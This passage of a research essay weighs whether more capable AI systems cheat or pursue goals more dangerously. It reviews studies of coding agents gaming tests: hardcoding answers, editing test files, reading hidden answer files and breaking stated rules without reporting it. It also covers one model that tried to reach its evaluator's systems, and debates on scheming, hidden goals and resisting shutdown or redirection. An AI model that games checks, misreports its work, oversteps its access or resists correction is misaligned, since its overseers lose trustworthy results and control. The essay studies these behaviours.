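The cheating also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues looked for solutions that copied expected answers from the visible tests or returned fixed values to pass them. The rate of such solutions for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 0.04 before any of this training to 0.41 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.03 after learning from the example solutions to 0.17 after reinforcement learning.

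These figures are shares of the solutions that passed the visible tests, so they can rise without any extra cheating. If a model produces 96 honest passes and 4 dishonest ones, its rate is 0.04. If training on puzzles makes it worse at programming and it produces only 46 honest passes, the same 4 cheats give a rate of 0.08. But a drop in honest passes can't explain most of the rise for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, because they would have to fall by about 94% to raise the rate to 0.41.

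### Where stronger models do better

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked coding agents to write whole programs, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of single features, while hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. The study defines the reward-hacking gap as

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

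Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps. The gaps also tended to be larger for longer programs, with the 90th percentile rising about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length.

Most of this gap isn't cheating in the ordinary sense. One agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns produced by its code for joining tables. Zhao and colleagues say the agent was not deliberately hacking, and deliberate exploits were rare among the programs they inspected. The trend mostly shows that more capable models write better programs. This is good news about flawed proxies, since a stronger model was more likely to deliver what the tests were meant to measure, but it is little evidence about whether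 stronger models are more inclined to cheat.

Harder optimization can replace a genuine solution with a cheat, as happened in one of the rare deliberate cases. An agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a computer can run. It wrote a genuine one that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and printed answers the agent had worked out beforehand with an existing compiler. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search program directing the agent kept it because its visible score was higher. Across the study, giving agents more rounds of search did not reliably reduce the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings the worst gaps grew.

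*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) comes closer to measuring deliberate cheating. The study gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems, along with test files that the agents could read and edit. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate of reward hacking fell as the models got better at the problems. Across all developers, the rate showed no significant trend over time.

Gabor and colleagues warn that the fall in cheating may be an effect of using a fixed set of problems. A stronger model solves more of them honestly, so it has less reason to cheat on them, but it may still cheat on harder ones. Results on their faulty problems suggest this could happen. In nine of the 154 problems, the tests rejected some correct answers or broke the problem's own rules, so an honest solution might fail. GPT-5 wrote expected answers into its code in four of those nine, but in only one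 of the 145 sound problems. Nine problems are too few to give a precise rate, but such a large gap is unlikely to be chance.

Thaman tested the same idea by making tasks harder without changing the available shortcuts. The median honest solution went from 12 steps to 23. The cheating rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Claude Opus 4.5. The increase for Claude Opus 4.5 is too small to be statistically significant by itself, but a rise in all 13 models is hard to attribute to chance. A model that never cheated on one set of tasks may therefore still cheat on a harder set.

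### When the shortcut is hard to find

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in games and had a program record whenever an agent used one. They varied how hard it was to cheat as well as how hard the task was. In the word-guessing game Wordle, the shortcut was a file containing the answer. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions told the agent where the file was. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys, with the key in a separate folder.

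Agents used the shortcut less as it became harder to reach. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file every time at the easiest level and never at the harder ones. Someone who saw only the harder levels would call them honest, when they may just have failed to find the file. In a separate experiment, Roth and colleagues made the games themselves harder, for example by allowing two guesses at the word instead of six, and most models then cheated more.

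A stronger agent therefore finds shortcuts that a weaker one would miss, but it also needs them less often.

Some of the behaviour these experiments count as cheating is ambiguous. The standard instructions gave agents access to the file system and didn't forbid them to read the answer file, and Roth and colleagues accept that an agent may open a file out of curiosity. Every model they tried hacked less often when explicitly forbidden to, but none stopped entirely.

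### Rates in 2026

The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, covers 20 models and averages each one's cheating rate over 25 scenarios built on ordinary tasks. In December 2026 the rates included 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest of these rates and is one of the strongest models available, which doesn't fit the expectation that cheating rises steadily with capability. But the models come from different developers, so the comparison can't show that capability lowered the rate.

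In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower spread. It gave five models hacking exercises with set limits and counted any action that went outside the task or broke a rule as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates across 475 runs per model: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear trend with capability and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially affect the behaviour.

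The numbers support that conclusion fairly well. The differences among models from the same developer are small enough to be chance. Taken together, however, the OpenAI models cheated in 12.7% of runs and the Anthropic models in 8.4%. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in a thousand. (Runs on the same exercise probably aren't fully independent, so the real evidence is somewhat weaker.)

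AISI also gives a reason not to rely on cheating rates alone. It had accidentally made one exercise impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. In a cheating rate, this counts as one instance, the same as looking up a solution online.

### A trend that reverses with the instructions

The widest comparison is *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, which tested 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag exercises under three sets of instructions. On average, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of exercises when the instructions didn't mention cheating. The rate was 18.6% when the instructions told them to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search for the answer, and 8.5% when the instructions listed the prohibited actions and warned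 that any of them would mean automatic failure.

The three versions of Claude Opus in the study show how much the instructions matter to a trend:

| Model | No rule | Plain rule | Rule with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4% | 30.4% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.5% | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.2% | 8.7% | 0% |

From the oldest version to the newest, cheating more than doubles when the models are given no rule, but falls by more than two thirds when they are given a plain one. Each model tried each exercise only once per set of instructions, and Kouremetis and colleagues advise readers to ignore differences of four exercises or fewer. The rise is eight exercises and the fall is five, so both exceed that threshold, the fall only narrowly. The pattern doesn't hold for every model family, since GPT-5.5 cheated less than GPT-5.4 under all three sets of instructions.

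Opus 4.8 could have solved many of the exercises it cheated on. It solved 8 of the 23 honestly when nobody had mentioned cheating, and 20 when the instructions included the plain rule.

The first column also may not measure cheating at all. The agents had a web search tool and no instruction against using it, and about 96% of the cheating under the first set involved searching for solutions, which many people would do too. Breaking a stated rule is closer to what the thesis is about, and the newest Claude Opus looks best on that measure.

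Even with the rule, eight models still passed at least one exercise by cheating. Seven models that had never searched their test environment for the answer began doing so. In seven cases, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

### Four causes that can push either way

At least four things affect a measured cheating rate: how well a model finds exploits, how inclined it is to use them, what developers have done to prevent cheating, and how hard the test is. A simple formula shows how they combine:

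cheating rate = N × F × U

N is the share of tasks on which the honest route fails or seems to take too much effort. F is the share of those tasks on which the agent finds a shortcut, and U is the share of these shortcuts that it uses. Test difficulty affects N, ability affects N and F, and U measures the agent's inclination to cheat. Countermeasures work by lowering F or U.

Suppose a school tries three versions of its score-raising agent, all equally inclined to cheat:

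| Version | N | F | U | Rate on a fixed test | Rate if tests get harder so that N stays at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 80% | 10% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Middling | 40% | 60% | 50% | 12% | 24% |
| Strong | 5% | 90% | 50% | 2% | 36% |

On the fixed test, comparing only the first two versions would show cheating tripling as capability increases, while comparing only the last two would show it falling by about four fifths. On tests that get harder as the agent improves, cheating rises throughout. The agent's inclination to cheat is the same in all these comparisons.

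The other causes can also produce either trend:

| Cause | How it could make stronger models cheat more | How it could make them cheat less |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to find exploits | They find shortcuts that weaker models miss | Their exploits become too subtle to detect, or they recognise a planted shortcut as a test |
| Inclination | Longer training rewards passing tests by any means | Longer training rewards doing what the user meant |
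| Countermeasures | Developers relax them to make agents more persistent | Developers remove cheating from training data, penalise it or block it |
| Test difficulty | Testers move to harder tasks as models improve | The test stays the same and gets easier for the model |

Khalifa and colleagues mainly changed the inclination to cheat, and this moved the cheating rate by more than 90 percentage points. Thaman made the test environment harder to exploit, for example by hiding the grader's files and checking each step. The average rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with no significant loss in completed tasks, but a model in the safer environment may be just as willing to cheat as before.

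A falling rate can also mean that detection has got worse. The models AISI tested often didn't mention their cheating in their written reasoning, and when AISI asked them afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. A tester who relied on either the reasoning or the answers would miss much of the cheating. If stronger models leave fewer traces, the true rate could rise while the measured rate falls. Roth and colleagues avoid most of this problem by planting the shortcuts themselves, although their program would still miss any shortcut they hadn't thought of.

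### Similar ability, different rates

Models of similar ability often cheat at very different rates. In Thaman's study, o3 completed 87.9% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5%, but o3 cheated in 11.8% of cases and Opus 4.5 in none. In Roth and colleagues' games, GLM-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 56.9% and 58.3% of the games they played without cheating, while their average hack rates were 25.9% and 9.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 of Kouremetis and colleagues' 23 exercises when there was no rule, and tried to cheat on 15, 10 and 5 of them.

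Correlations calculated from the three studies' published figures show much the same pattern. A correlation of 1 would mean that cheating rises with capability in a perfect straight line, and 0 would mean that the two have no straight-line relationship.

| Study | Models | Measure of capability | Correlation with cheating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 | Tasks completed | 0.26 | −0.34 to 0.71 |
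| Kouremetis and colleagues | 22 | Exercises solved honestly under the strictest rule | 0.20 | −0.24 to 0.57 |
| Roth and colleagues | 12 | Games won without cheating | 0.33 | −0.30 to 0.76 |

For Kouremetis and colleagues, cheating means attempts made when there was no rule. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in cheating that is associated with capability, at most 11%. The largest of the three correlations depends heavily on one weak model, Gemma 4 31B, and drops to 0.08 without it.

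All three correlations are slightly positive, and the intervals are wide enough to include a moderate rise in cheating with capability. The studies also test mostly recent models from large developers, and a trend can be hard to see over such a narrow range of capability. So the results don't rule out an effect. But among the models people use, capability is a weak predictor of how often a model will cheat, and training seems to matter much more.

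This counts against a strong form of the trend version, in which greater strength makes agents behave worse largely regardless of how developers train them. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the target, because nearly all these agents had the same kind of job, passing a test or winning a game. The studies therefore don't show whether strong agents with other kinds of jobs would cheat less. Training may still have given the models different targets of their own, such as passing the test by any means or solving the problem as the user intended. If so, a better target can keep a strong model fairly honest, at least at the strengths tested so far. A defender of the thesis could reply that the honest-looking models merely recognise the tests, but would need evidence for this.

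This evidence hardly affects the limit version of the claim. Of the 22 models Kouremetis and colleagues tested, 21 cheated at least once when there was no rule, but that mainly supports A1, the premise that goal specifications are imperfect, which few people dispute.

### A study that could decide the trend

A better study would start from one base model, because comparisons between finished products mix all four causes. Researchers could train it by reinforcement learning in three ways. One would reward only passing visible tests, another would do the same after removing examples of cheating from the earlier training data, and the last would also penalise any cheating that a monitor catches. They would continue each run well past the usual amount of training, save five checkpoints from it, and test every checkpoint on four unrelated jobs, such as writing programs, winning word games, cutting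 a simulated heating bill and scheduling buses.

Researchers would give each checkpoint tasks that it solves about half the time when no shortcut is available, so that difficulty stays constant. They would plant shortcuts that a program can recognise, explicitly forbid them, and record how much damage each one does. They would also tell a second copy of each checkpoint to find and use the shortcut, to separate ability from inclination. If the instructed copy succeeds in 60% of runs and the ordinary copy cheats in 6%, the ordinary copy is using roughly a tenth of the shortcuts it is able to use. Some tasks should be disguised as routine work, in case the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

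The study would be large but feasible. An 80% chance of telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate requires about 430 runs for each combination of training, checkpoint and job. With three kinds of training, five checkpoints and four jobs, the 60 combinations would need roughly 26,000 runs, not counting the instructed copies and the disguised tasks. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports, those runs would cost between about $130,000 and $1.3 million, plus the cost of training.

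The researchers should publish in advance what would count for and against the trend version. Under a reasonable rule, it would pass if cheating, or the average damage from cheating, rises clearly from the first checkpoint to the last in at least three of the four jobs, however the model was trained. If the rise appears only when training rewards nothing but passing the tests, training matters more than strength over that range, and developers can do something about it. If neither cheating nor damage rises even though the instructed copies find more and more shortcuts, the stronger agents are leaving more of them unused, and the trend version is wrong about cheating at those strengths.

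## Whether stronger systems act more like pursuers of one goal

A system can get better at programming, passing exams or even cheating without steering toward any one outcome for long. The target-independence thesis is about systems that steer, so evidence about capable AI bears on it only if systems steer more as they become more capable. If capable systems turn out to be large collections of useful habits, the thesis might be true of strong optimizers but have little relevance to the AI that companies build.

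### Long tasks and wanting

In 2023, critics pointed out that language models didn't seem to want anything, and asked when the people who had expected goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large, novel engineering projects or writing a series of books full of foreshadowing, and that these two facts were more or less the same.

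Soares used "wanting" to describe only a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome, in this sense, if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. An ordinary blender doesn't want to blend apples, but the word would begin to fit one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, so Soares treated wanting as a matter of degree.

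He argued that long tasks in the real world keep producing surprises. A school agent that spends a year raising test scores will meet a broken server, a teachers' strike and a change of syllabus. If it switched to a different aim after each setback, it would never finish, so an agent that reliably finishes must keep returning to the same aim. Soares found this almost tautological.

His second claim, for which he admitted giving even less argument, was that the system's aim needn't be the one developers trained it on or asked it for. His example was that natural selection favored reproduction, but people wanted good meals and admiring friends, and later invented birth control. An AI that was very good at removing obstacles but had the wrong aim would treat people who tried to shut it down as another obstacle. The danger depends on both claims, because a system that fits only the first could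 simply be completing the tasks it was given.

The first claim is also close to circular. If a "long task" just means reaching an outcome despite obstacles, then being good at long tasks counts as wanting by definition, and no observation could separate the two. To test the claim, researchers would have to measure them separately, for example by giving agents long tasks in which nothing goes wrong and short tasks in which a lot does. If agents improved greatly at the long tasks but still gave up or got sidetracked when a short one went wrong, Soares would be mistaken.

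### A want that changes with the question

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but thought Soares overstated the link with long tasks. A system that is good at finding the action that would most increase X may be just as good at finding the one that would most increase Y. Somebody can ask the school's agent how to raise test scores, then how to cut the heating bill, and each time get a good plan that includes ways around the obstacles. Under Soares's definition, the agent wants whatever the latest request names. Arguments about AI risk depend on a want that people can't change by asking and can't easily discover by testing. Christiano thought Soares's case was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two meanings.

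Another participant answered that a want people can see and control is still a want, and that control is a separate question for later. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it also means that success at long tasks doesn't confirm the part of the claim about danger.

The two sides also disagreed about whether the persistence has to be in the AI itself. Soares had argued elsewhere that nobody can write out a full plan for a complicated project in advance, any more than a chess program can list all its moves before the game, so something has to keep reasoning as events unfold. Critics replied that a person or a simple program could ask the system a new question after each surprise. One of them imagined a six-month project in which a human rates each hour of the AI's work by how much it seems to help. An AI trained this way might aim only to please the rater for the next hour, even though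 the project as a whole moves toward a distant goal. Nobody in the exchange knew how much this would reduce performance.

Grace describes systems that reliably bring about an outcome without seizing every opportunity to do so. Such a system could even consist of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". A house-tidying system of this kind wouldn't try to make itself more consistent. Pressure toward consistency may also fail to produce it. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, rates bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that oranges sometimes come out above pears and sometimes below, and decides to rate them equally. It now rates bananas, oranges and pears equally but still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace also expects customers to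 avoid systems that pursue goals too zealously, for the same reason that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI couldn't do before it wanted things, and a point at which he would change his mind. Christiano suspected that Soares would still be making the same argument after AI had sped up research tenfold. Someone else offered a test that Soares had proposed in a related discussion. Developers would train a model only on text from before 1990 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. They would then see whether it reinvented the idea that the machine should be pointed at human values indirectly, since nobody can write those values down. This tests deep and original thinking at best. A model could pass without pursuing anything, so the test doesn't answer Christiano's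 question.

Christiano's own expectation is easier to check. He thought a system that earns high reward across many contexts is likely to want reward, or something correlated with it, and that each new model provides evidence on this. Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, in which models learned to rewrite their own tests, provides evidence of that kind.

### Two forecasts and the tasks of 2026

One commenter asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from its rivals, and predicted the opposite of what he expected, that AI would complete long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without a general goal that carried over between situations. The commenter gave a 70% chance that by December 1, 2025, AI could write novels that blinded raters preferred at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the commenter gave an 85% chance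 that an AI about as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The combined probability of both is about 60%.

Readers could settle the first part by comparing novels. The second part has no agreed test because nobody in the discussion defined "tool-like". One participant said a precise definition would require many more scientific insights. The commenter answered that a bet needs only human judges and could be left unresolved in unclear cases. That seems right, but the two sides never agreed on terms.

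AI is no longer poor at long engineering work, so by Soares's reasoning it should now want more. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Max Woolf, who tried to make Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 fail by giving them complex jobs that would have taken him months, and found that they kept doing them correctly. This is one person's experience, but it fits the long time horizon that METR measured for Opus 4.6. In ordinary workplaces, though, agents seem to manage only much shorter tasks, as Naam found.

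Stronger systems do seem to act more like pursuers of one goal within a single task. The model that AISI accidentally gave an impossible exercise kept looking for a way round it, which is what Soares meant by removing obstacles. But people can still change what agents do by instructing them. Cheating fell when Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents explicit rules. On the evidence so far, Soares was largely right about persistence within a task, and the commenter's forecast that no general goal would come with it has been fairly accurate. Neither result comes from a controlled comparison, and developers have deliberately trained agents both to persist and to follow instructions.

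### Splitting mistakes into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took a different approach and looked at how models fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake each time it faces the same task. A model that is a "hot mess" should make different mistakes. They separated the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

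Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around that average. The share of error that comes from variance is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures average out to the right answer.

Suppose a school wants its classrooms at 20°C and runs an old heating controller on many identical mornings. The rooms reach 26°C on half of them and 22°C on the other half. The average is 24°C, which is 4 degrees too high, so bias² is 16. Each result is 2 degrees from the average, so the variance is 4. The total error is 20, and variance makes up 20% of it. A new controller reaches 21.5°C on half the mornings and 19.5°C on the others. Its bias² is 0.25 and its variance is 1, so variance makes up 80% of the total error of 1.25.

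The new controller has a sixteenth of the error and a quarter of the variance, but four times the variance share. By Soares's definition, it also "wants" 20°C more strongly than the old one did, since it comes closer to that temperature every morning. So a system's variance share can rise even as its steering improves.

Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, which come in several sizes. The tasks included two multiple-choice exams (GPQA, on graduate-level science, and MMLU, on general knowledge), repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to things like being switched off. Each model attempted each item at least 30 times. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which of the software's tests each attempt passed and compared that result with passing every test.

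| What changes | What happens to the variance share |
|---|---|
| The model meets questions on which it reasons longer | It rises |
| The model reasons longer than usual on the same question | It rises, with similar accuracy |
| The user allows more reasoning | It falls slightly, except for Sonnet 4 |
| The researchers average several answers | It falls |
| A larger model answers easy questions | It falls |
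| A larger model answers the hardest questions | It stays level or rises, with a lot of noise |

The link with reasoning length was the most consistent result and held for every frontier model and task in the study. Model size predicted the variance share less well. In one example, which the researchers picked because the answers varied unusually widely, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two answers on almost every attempt. A model with a firm wish to survive, and no reason to hide it, would presumably have given the same answer each time.

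The second and third rows of the table may be compatible. An attempt that runs long without being told to may do so because the model is confused, whereas a larger reasoning allowance gives every attempt more room to correct mistakes. If so, long reasoning is partly a symptom of scattered answers rather than their cause. Averaging answers helps because it divides the variance by the number of answers, though it leaves the bias unchanged. But an agent can't average over several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as deleting a database.

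### Models trained to imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to behave as optimizers. They wrote a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function in four dimensions. They recorded 20,000 of its runs and trained networks with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to predict each next step. Each trained network then generated 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, and the researchers measured how far it ended from the lowest point.

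Larger networks had less bias and less variance, but bias shrank much faster as size increased. The researchers conclude that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it consistently over many steps. This is mildly good news, because people like Soares worry about the reverse order, in which a system becomes a competent optimizer before it has the right target.

However, the networks always took the step to which they assigned the highest probability, so the variance comes from where the walks started, not from repeating the same attempt. Reaching one outcome from many starting points is Soares's test for wanting, and the larger networks did better on it. The experiment supports his expectation that more capable systems steer more reliably, and also suggests that they may steer toward what their developers trained them to reach. It can't show whether that target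 was safe, because the researchers gave the networks perfect examples of the right behaviour.

### Whether the measure captures goal pursuit

The "Hot Mess" paper's abstract concludes that future AI may cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that the paper's measure, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can't support this conclusion. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have a variance share of at least 99.9%, yet it would almost never fail and could pursue goals very well. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has a variance share of zero.

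Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model and explained that the study examines only what the remaining failures look like. He thought the nearly perfect model would be much better to have than one whose few failures all pointed the same way, because its stray goals would differ between copies and over time. This would matter a great deal for a takeover, which needs many steps in one direction. A system with a 90% chance of keeping the same stray goal from one step to the next would keep it through 50 steps only about 0.5% of the time.

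But the study compares separate attempts and mostly doesn't measure whether a model's mistakes are consistent within a single attempt. Suppose the school's agent goes wrong in ten runs, and in each run it picks a different school system, locks the staff out and skilfully defends its control. The variance between runs would be high, even though the agent pursued a bad goal with determination in each one. David Johnston, who partly defended the paper in a reply to RobertM, considers such an agent unstable, because an agent that chose its goal at random might choose another the next day unless it remembered the first. But current agents can keep notes, so his point is only partly reassuring.

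Scatter can also be deliberate. Another reader pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to randomize. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably, and anyone who scored each bet against a single correct one would mistake that skill for noise.

In a first reply, the paper's team conceded that the term "coherence" had caused confusion, suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment. The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* in the conference listing calls the measure "incoherence", while the revised paper calls it "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post and revised it, but stood by the paper.

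The two sides also disagree about model size. RobertM notes that for Google's Gemma 3 models, the variance share fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Sohl-Dickstein replies that intelligence and scattered errors went together in two of the three settings the paper highlights, namely the experiment with small networks and a survey in which 11 people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models. Some participants ranked them by intelligence and the rest by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent, but lower coherence doesn't necessarily mean less danger, since being less single-minded than worms has not made humans less dangerous to them. For language models doing real tasks, the effect of size is mixed.

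*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questions the more consistent finding about reasoning length. On many exam questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can justify almost any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. This explanation is reasonable for the exams but less obvious for the software repairs, where attempts with more actions also had a higher variance share. Still, a longer repair may also offer more ways to go wrong.

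Scattered failures would still be some evidence against one theory of how AI goes wrong, in which a system's general competence outruns its alignment. Johnston points out that failures of this kind should look competent and consistent. For example, a game-playing agent reliably ran to the right when its designers wanted it to fetch a coin. RobertM answers that a scheming model could look scattered and friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. Sohl-Dickstein would count a schemer's failures as bias, but tests can detect that bias only if they include a situation in which the schemer acts.

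### The case the study leaves out

All the study's main tasks have a known right answer, and Hägele and colleagues believe that the training objectives behind them were not meaningfully wrong. But the case for the thesis assumes that the objective is flawed. They therefore divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended.

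Suppose the school mounts its thermometer beside a draughty window, where it reads 2 degrees too low. A poor controller's errors vary from morning to morning. A perfect controller makes the thermometer read exactly 20°C every morning, so the rooms are always at 22°C. Improving the controller has made its error completely consistent, with zero variance and a squared error of 2², or 4, that is all bias.

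Hägele and colleagues worry that this would happen where developers specify objectives badly, because greater capability removes the other two sources of error and leaves the flaw in the objective. Their results therefore don't contradict the limit version of the thesis or bear on its starting premise, A1. They count against a different route to disaster, in which a system trained on a good objective ends up competently pursuing something else.

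### Consistency and retargeting as tests

Researchers could test consistency directly by giving weaker and stronger agents the same job in different words, in different settings and with different things going wrong. Finding that stronger agents reached the assigned outcome more often under all these changes would confirm Soares's first claim. It would be only weak evidence of danger, because a reliable tool would do the same.

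The more worrying result would be an agent that pursues the same unassigned goal whatever its task. Suppose researchers tell the school's agent in separate runs to raise test scores, cut the heating bill and schedule the buses, and on all three tasks it also works to keep one particular head teacher in office, which doesn't help with any of them. If this happened in 1% of runs with a weak agent and 30% with a strong one, it would support Soares's second claim, that capable systems acquire targets their developers didn't choose.

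Continued obedience to new instructions would count against that claim, but how much depends on when the instructions come. If an agent raises test scores on Monday and cuts the heating bill in a fresh session on Tuesday, that shows only that the instruction sets its target. The agent might still be a dangerous optimizer of test scores throughout Monday, and the thesis holds that almost any target it was given would be dangerous if it were strong enough.

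Changing the instruction halfway through a job is a better test. An agent that strongly optimizes test scores has the same reason to resist a switch to the heating bill as it has to resist retraining. It might ignore the new instruction, delay acting on it or prevent anyone from sending one. Suppose a defender of the thesis predicts that agents above a stated strength will resist at least 20% of the time when they have a realistic way to do so. If 50 independent runs under those conditions produced no resistance, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, since the chance of that result if the prediction were true would be at most about 1 in 70,000.

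A defender could reply that such an agent does have a single goal, which is to follow the latest instruction. That description fits any obedient system, so we can test it only if it predicts something beyond obedience. An agent that optimized hard for following instructions would try to get easy instructions, perhaps by persuading the staff to ask for less or by writing instructions to itself. If stronger agents accept hard instructions as readily as easy ones and never try to influence which instructions they receive, then they aren't strongly optimizing for obedience either.

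## What the good behaviour of capable assistants shows

More than a billion people use AI, and hardly anyone has caught an assistant trying to gain power for itself. These assistants now do expert work. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model designed three working electronic devices before its release, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check. If strong optimization is dangerous whatever its target, one might expect systems this capable to have done more harm.

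Barnett and colleagues make this argument from absence in their essay. Every day, millions of people use AIs in situations that never appeared in the training data, and developers keep giving the models new tools. Yet people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone, which is what Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict. (Their charge that the theory is unfalsifiable is a separate complaint.)

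### Friendly by training

Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page on their book's website, that helpful behaviour in ordinary conditions doesn't show that an AI deeply wants to help. An AI with strange drives that happen to coincide with helpfulness in those conditions would behave the same way. They add that developers train a model repeatedly until it says it is friendly, so that statement is hardly evidence about its motives. A model can play a friendly character without becoming friendly, just as it can play a grizzled sea captain without becoming one.

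Yudkowsky and Soares look at unusual cases, such as chatbots that feed the delusions of vulnerable users. When asked about this in the abstract, the same models describe it as harmful and wrong, yet they still do it several hours into a conversation. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a model may lose access to its knowledge in a long conversation, or may be pursuing something other than friendliness, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction, but they admit that they can only speculate.

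Barnett and colleagues object that strange behaviour under jailbreaks tells us little, because there is no reason to expect adversaries to choose a superintelligent AI's inputs. This objection is fair for jailbreaks but doesn't apply to the delusion cases, where the users weren't trying to make the chatbot misbehave. However, a chatbot that goes along with whoever is talking to it doesn't seem to be pursuing any goal very strongly.

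Their main rejoinder uses the example of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. Many goals could lead someone to share food, and one could say that most of them aren't generous. But nobody should take the poisoning idea seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

Suppose a poisoner would certainly bring cookies this month, while a harmless coworker has a 10% chance of bringing them. If a coworker brings cookies, the odds that they are a poisoner rise tenfold. But if only one coworker in a hundred million is a poisoner, the chance is still only about one in ten million. We eat the cookies because we already know that coworkers are very unlikely to be poisoners, and the offer itself gives us no further reassurance.

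Barnett and colleagues are right that a sinister explanation can fit friendly behaviour and still be very unlikely. But the coworker example works because everyone agrees on how rare poisoners are, and the two sides dispute how rare dangerous motives are among AIs. AI assistants, unlike the coworker, were also trained until they acted friendly. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument has a similar gap. They say that most goals that would make an AI enjoy acting friendly end badly when it pursues them hard, but "most", like "virtually any", depends on how the possible goals are weighted.

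An AI's motives also matter less to the target-independence thesis than to the book's argument. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the website, argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. It adds that a superintelligence with all of humanity's values except a preference for novelty might still produce a bad outcome. Even proof that today's assistants mean well would count against the thesis only if they were also strong optimizers.

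### Five explanations

The good behaviour has at least five possible explanations, and more than one may be true. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one condition at a time:

| Why assistants behave well | Observation that the other explanations don't predict | If this is the reason, the thesis is |
|---|---|---|
| They are not strong optimizers | They leave large gains untaken even when the gains are harmless, allowed and within reach | Untested |
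| A well-chosen target made them safe | Equally strong copies with other targets do harm in the same conditions | Contradicted |
| The danger threshold is higher | Harm begins when only the strength of optimization increases | Still possible |
| They lack opportunity | Harm begins when a real route to power opens | Still possible |
| They behave differently when watched | Harm begins when the signs of a test disappear | Still possible |

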